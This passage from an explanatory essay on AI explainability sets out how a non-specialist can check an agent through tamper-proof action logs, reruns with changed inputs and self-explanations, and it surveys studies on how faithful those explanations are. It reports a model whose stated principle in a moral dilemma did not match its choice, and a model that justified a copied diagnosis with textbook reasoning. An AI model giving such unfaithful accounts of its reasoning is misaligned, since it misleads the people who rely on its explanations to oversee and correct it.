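### What the planner can use

Even a perfect scan would mean little to most people who work with an agent. In *Explainable AI Reloaded*, Ehsan and Riedl (2024) ask how knowing what activates neuron 2142 would help a student called Nadeem do his homework better. He could not see that neuron anyway, because companies run their largest models on their own servers and do not let customers inspect the internal activity. A supplier could run the scan itself and send the planner a plain warning, but then she would have to trust the supplier's interpretation.

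Ehsan and Riedl conclude that an explanation should give its user something to act on, and that this doesn't require access to the model. The planner has several kinds of evidence that meet this standard, and a specialist would use most of them differently.

| Evidence | Use to a specialist | Use to a work partner |
|---|---|---|
| A reason given afterwards | A hypothesis to test on the network | A claim to compare with what she knows |
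| The chain of thought | Warning signs across thousands of tasks | Assumptions and mistakes the text states openly |
| Readings of internal activity | Influences that the text leaves out | Little, unless somebody translates them |
| A log of actions | The exact sequence of events in a failure | What data the agent opened, and what it changed |
| A rerun with one input changed | A measurement of how much that input matters | A direct answer to "Would it have decided otherwise?" |

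The last two do not depend on the model's account of itself. Ordinary software can record each file an agent opens and each change it makes, and engineers can keep that record where the agent cannot alter it. In the bottling plant, the planner could see in the log that the agent read the vibration sensor on Tuesday and that a separate risk program then lowered its risk estimate. She would not need a faithful explanation from the language model to discover the suspicious reading.

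A log shows what information the agent had but not what influenced its choice. To find that out, the planner needs to rerun the agent several times with the new sensor readings and several times without them, because a language model can give different outputs for identical input, as *From Plausible to Actionable* warns. If the agent chooses Friday in nine of ten runs with the readings and Wednesday in nine of ten without them, the readings almost certainly influence its choice.

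### When imperfect reasons may be enough

The case for accepting imperfect reasons is that people can often use an explanation without knowing where it came from. Barez and colleagues, who are critical of written reasoning, describe a model that reaches the right diagnosis by copying from similar cases in its training data, then justifies it with textbook medicine. The explanation is unfaithful, but a doctor can still check it against the patient's symptoms and test results. An accountant who checks an agent's exchange rate against the bank's rate does not need to know how the agent chose it. Human colleagues cannot always identify the causes of their own choices either.

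Some experiments suggest that self-explanations contain more truth than the hint tests imply. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, start from the idea that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. They asked 18 models for decisions and explanations, for instance about whether a patient had heart disease. Five other language models then predicted the decision for a similar patient, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieved:

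gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the observers are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 78% with it, the gain is the 8-point improvement divided by the 30% they originally got wrong, or about 27%. Across 7,000 pairs of cases, the gain was between 11% and 37%, depending on the model. Explanations written by a different model that had made the same decision helped less, even when that model was stronger. This suggests that a model's explanations draw on some information about itself that other models lack.

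Between 5% and 15% of explanations misled all five observers. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should drive on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to drive on, and gave the principle of not taking active measures as its reason. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, so anyone who had relied on the stated principle to predict its choice would have been wrong.

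The observers were also language models, so the study does not show that people would predict any better. It is also unclear whether larger models will solve the problem. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to make a small edit to an input that would reverse their own decision, then tested whether the edit did so. The success rate was 12 percentage points higher with each doubling of model size. Mayne and colleagues found a similar trend in one family of models and signs of it in another, but no clear trend among the largest commercial models. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes measuring faithfulness as an unsolved problem, since different tests can lead to different conclusions about the same model.

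That study's format would suit the planner. She could ask the agent what would have kept the repair on Wednesday, change that one input, and see whether the agent moves the repair back to Wednesday. This test works even if the agent has no insight into itself.

The main danger is that a plausible explanation makes people stop checking. Martens and colleagues describe a doctor who follows bad advice because the explanation fits what the doctor already believes, although it doesn't match how the model works. The textbook diagnosis carries the same risk. If the model copied it from cases that resemble this patient only superficially, the diagnosis may be wrong, but the medical argument for it will sound just as good.

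Some explanations are also hard to check, like those for the visual puzzles. If an agent ranks 200 job applicants and explains that the first has "stronger leadership potential", the employer has no fact to look up. The employer can change the applicant's name or age and run the ranking again, but this can only reveal influences that somebody thinks to test. In this kind of work, the employer has to rely much more on the stated reason, and a plausible but unfaithful one could hide discrimination from both the employer and the applicant.
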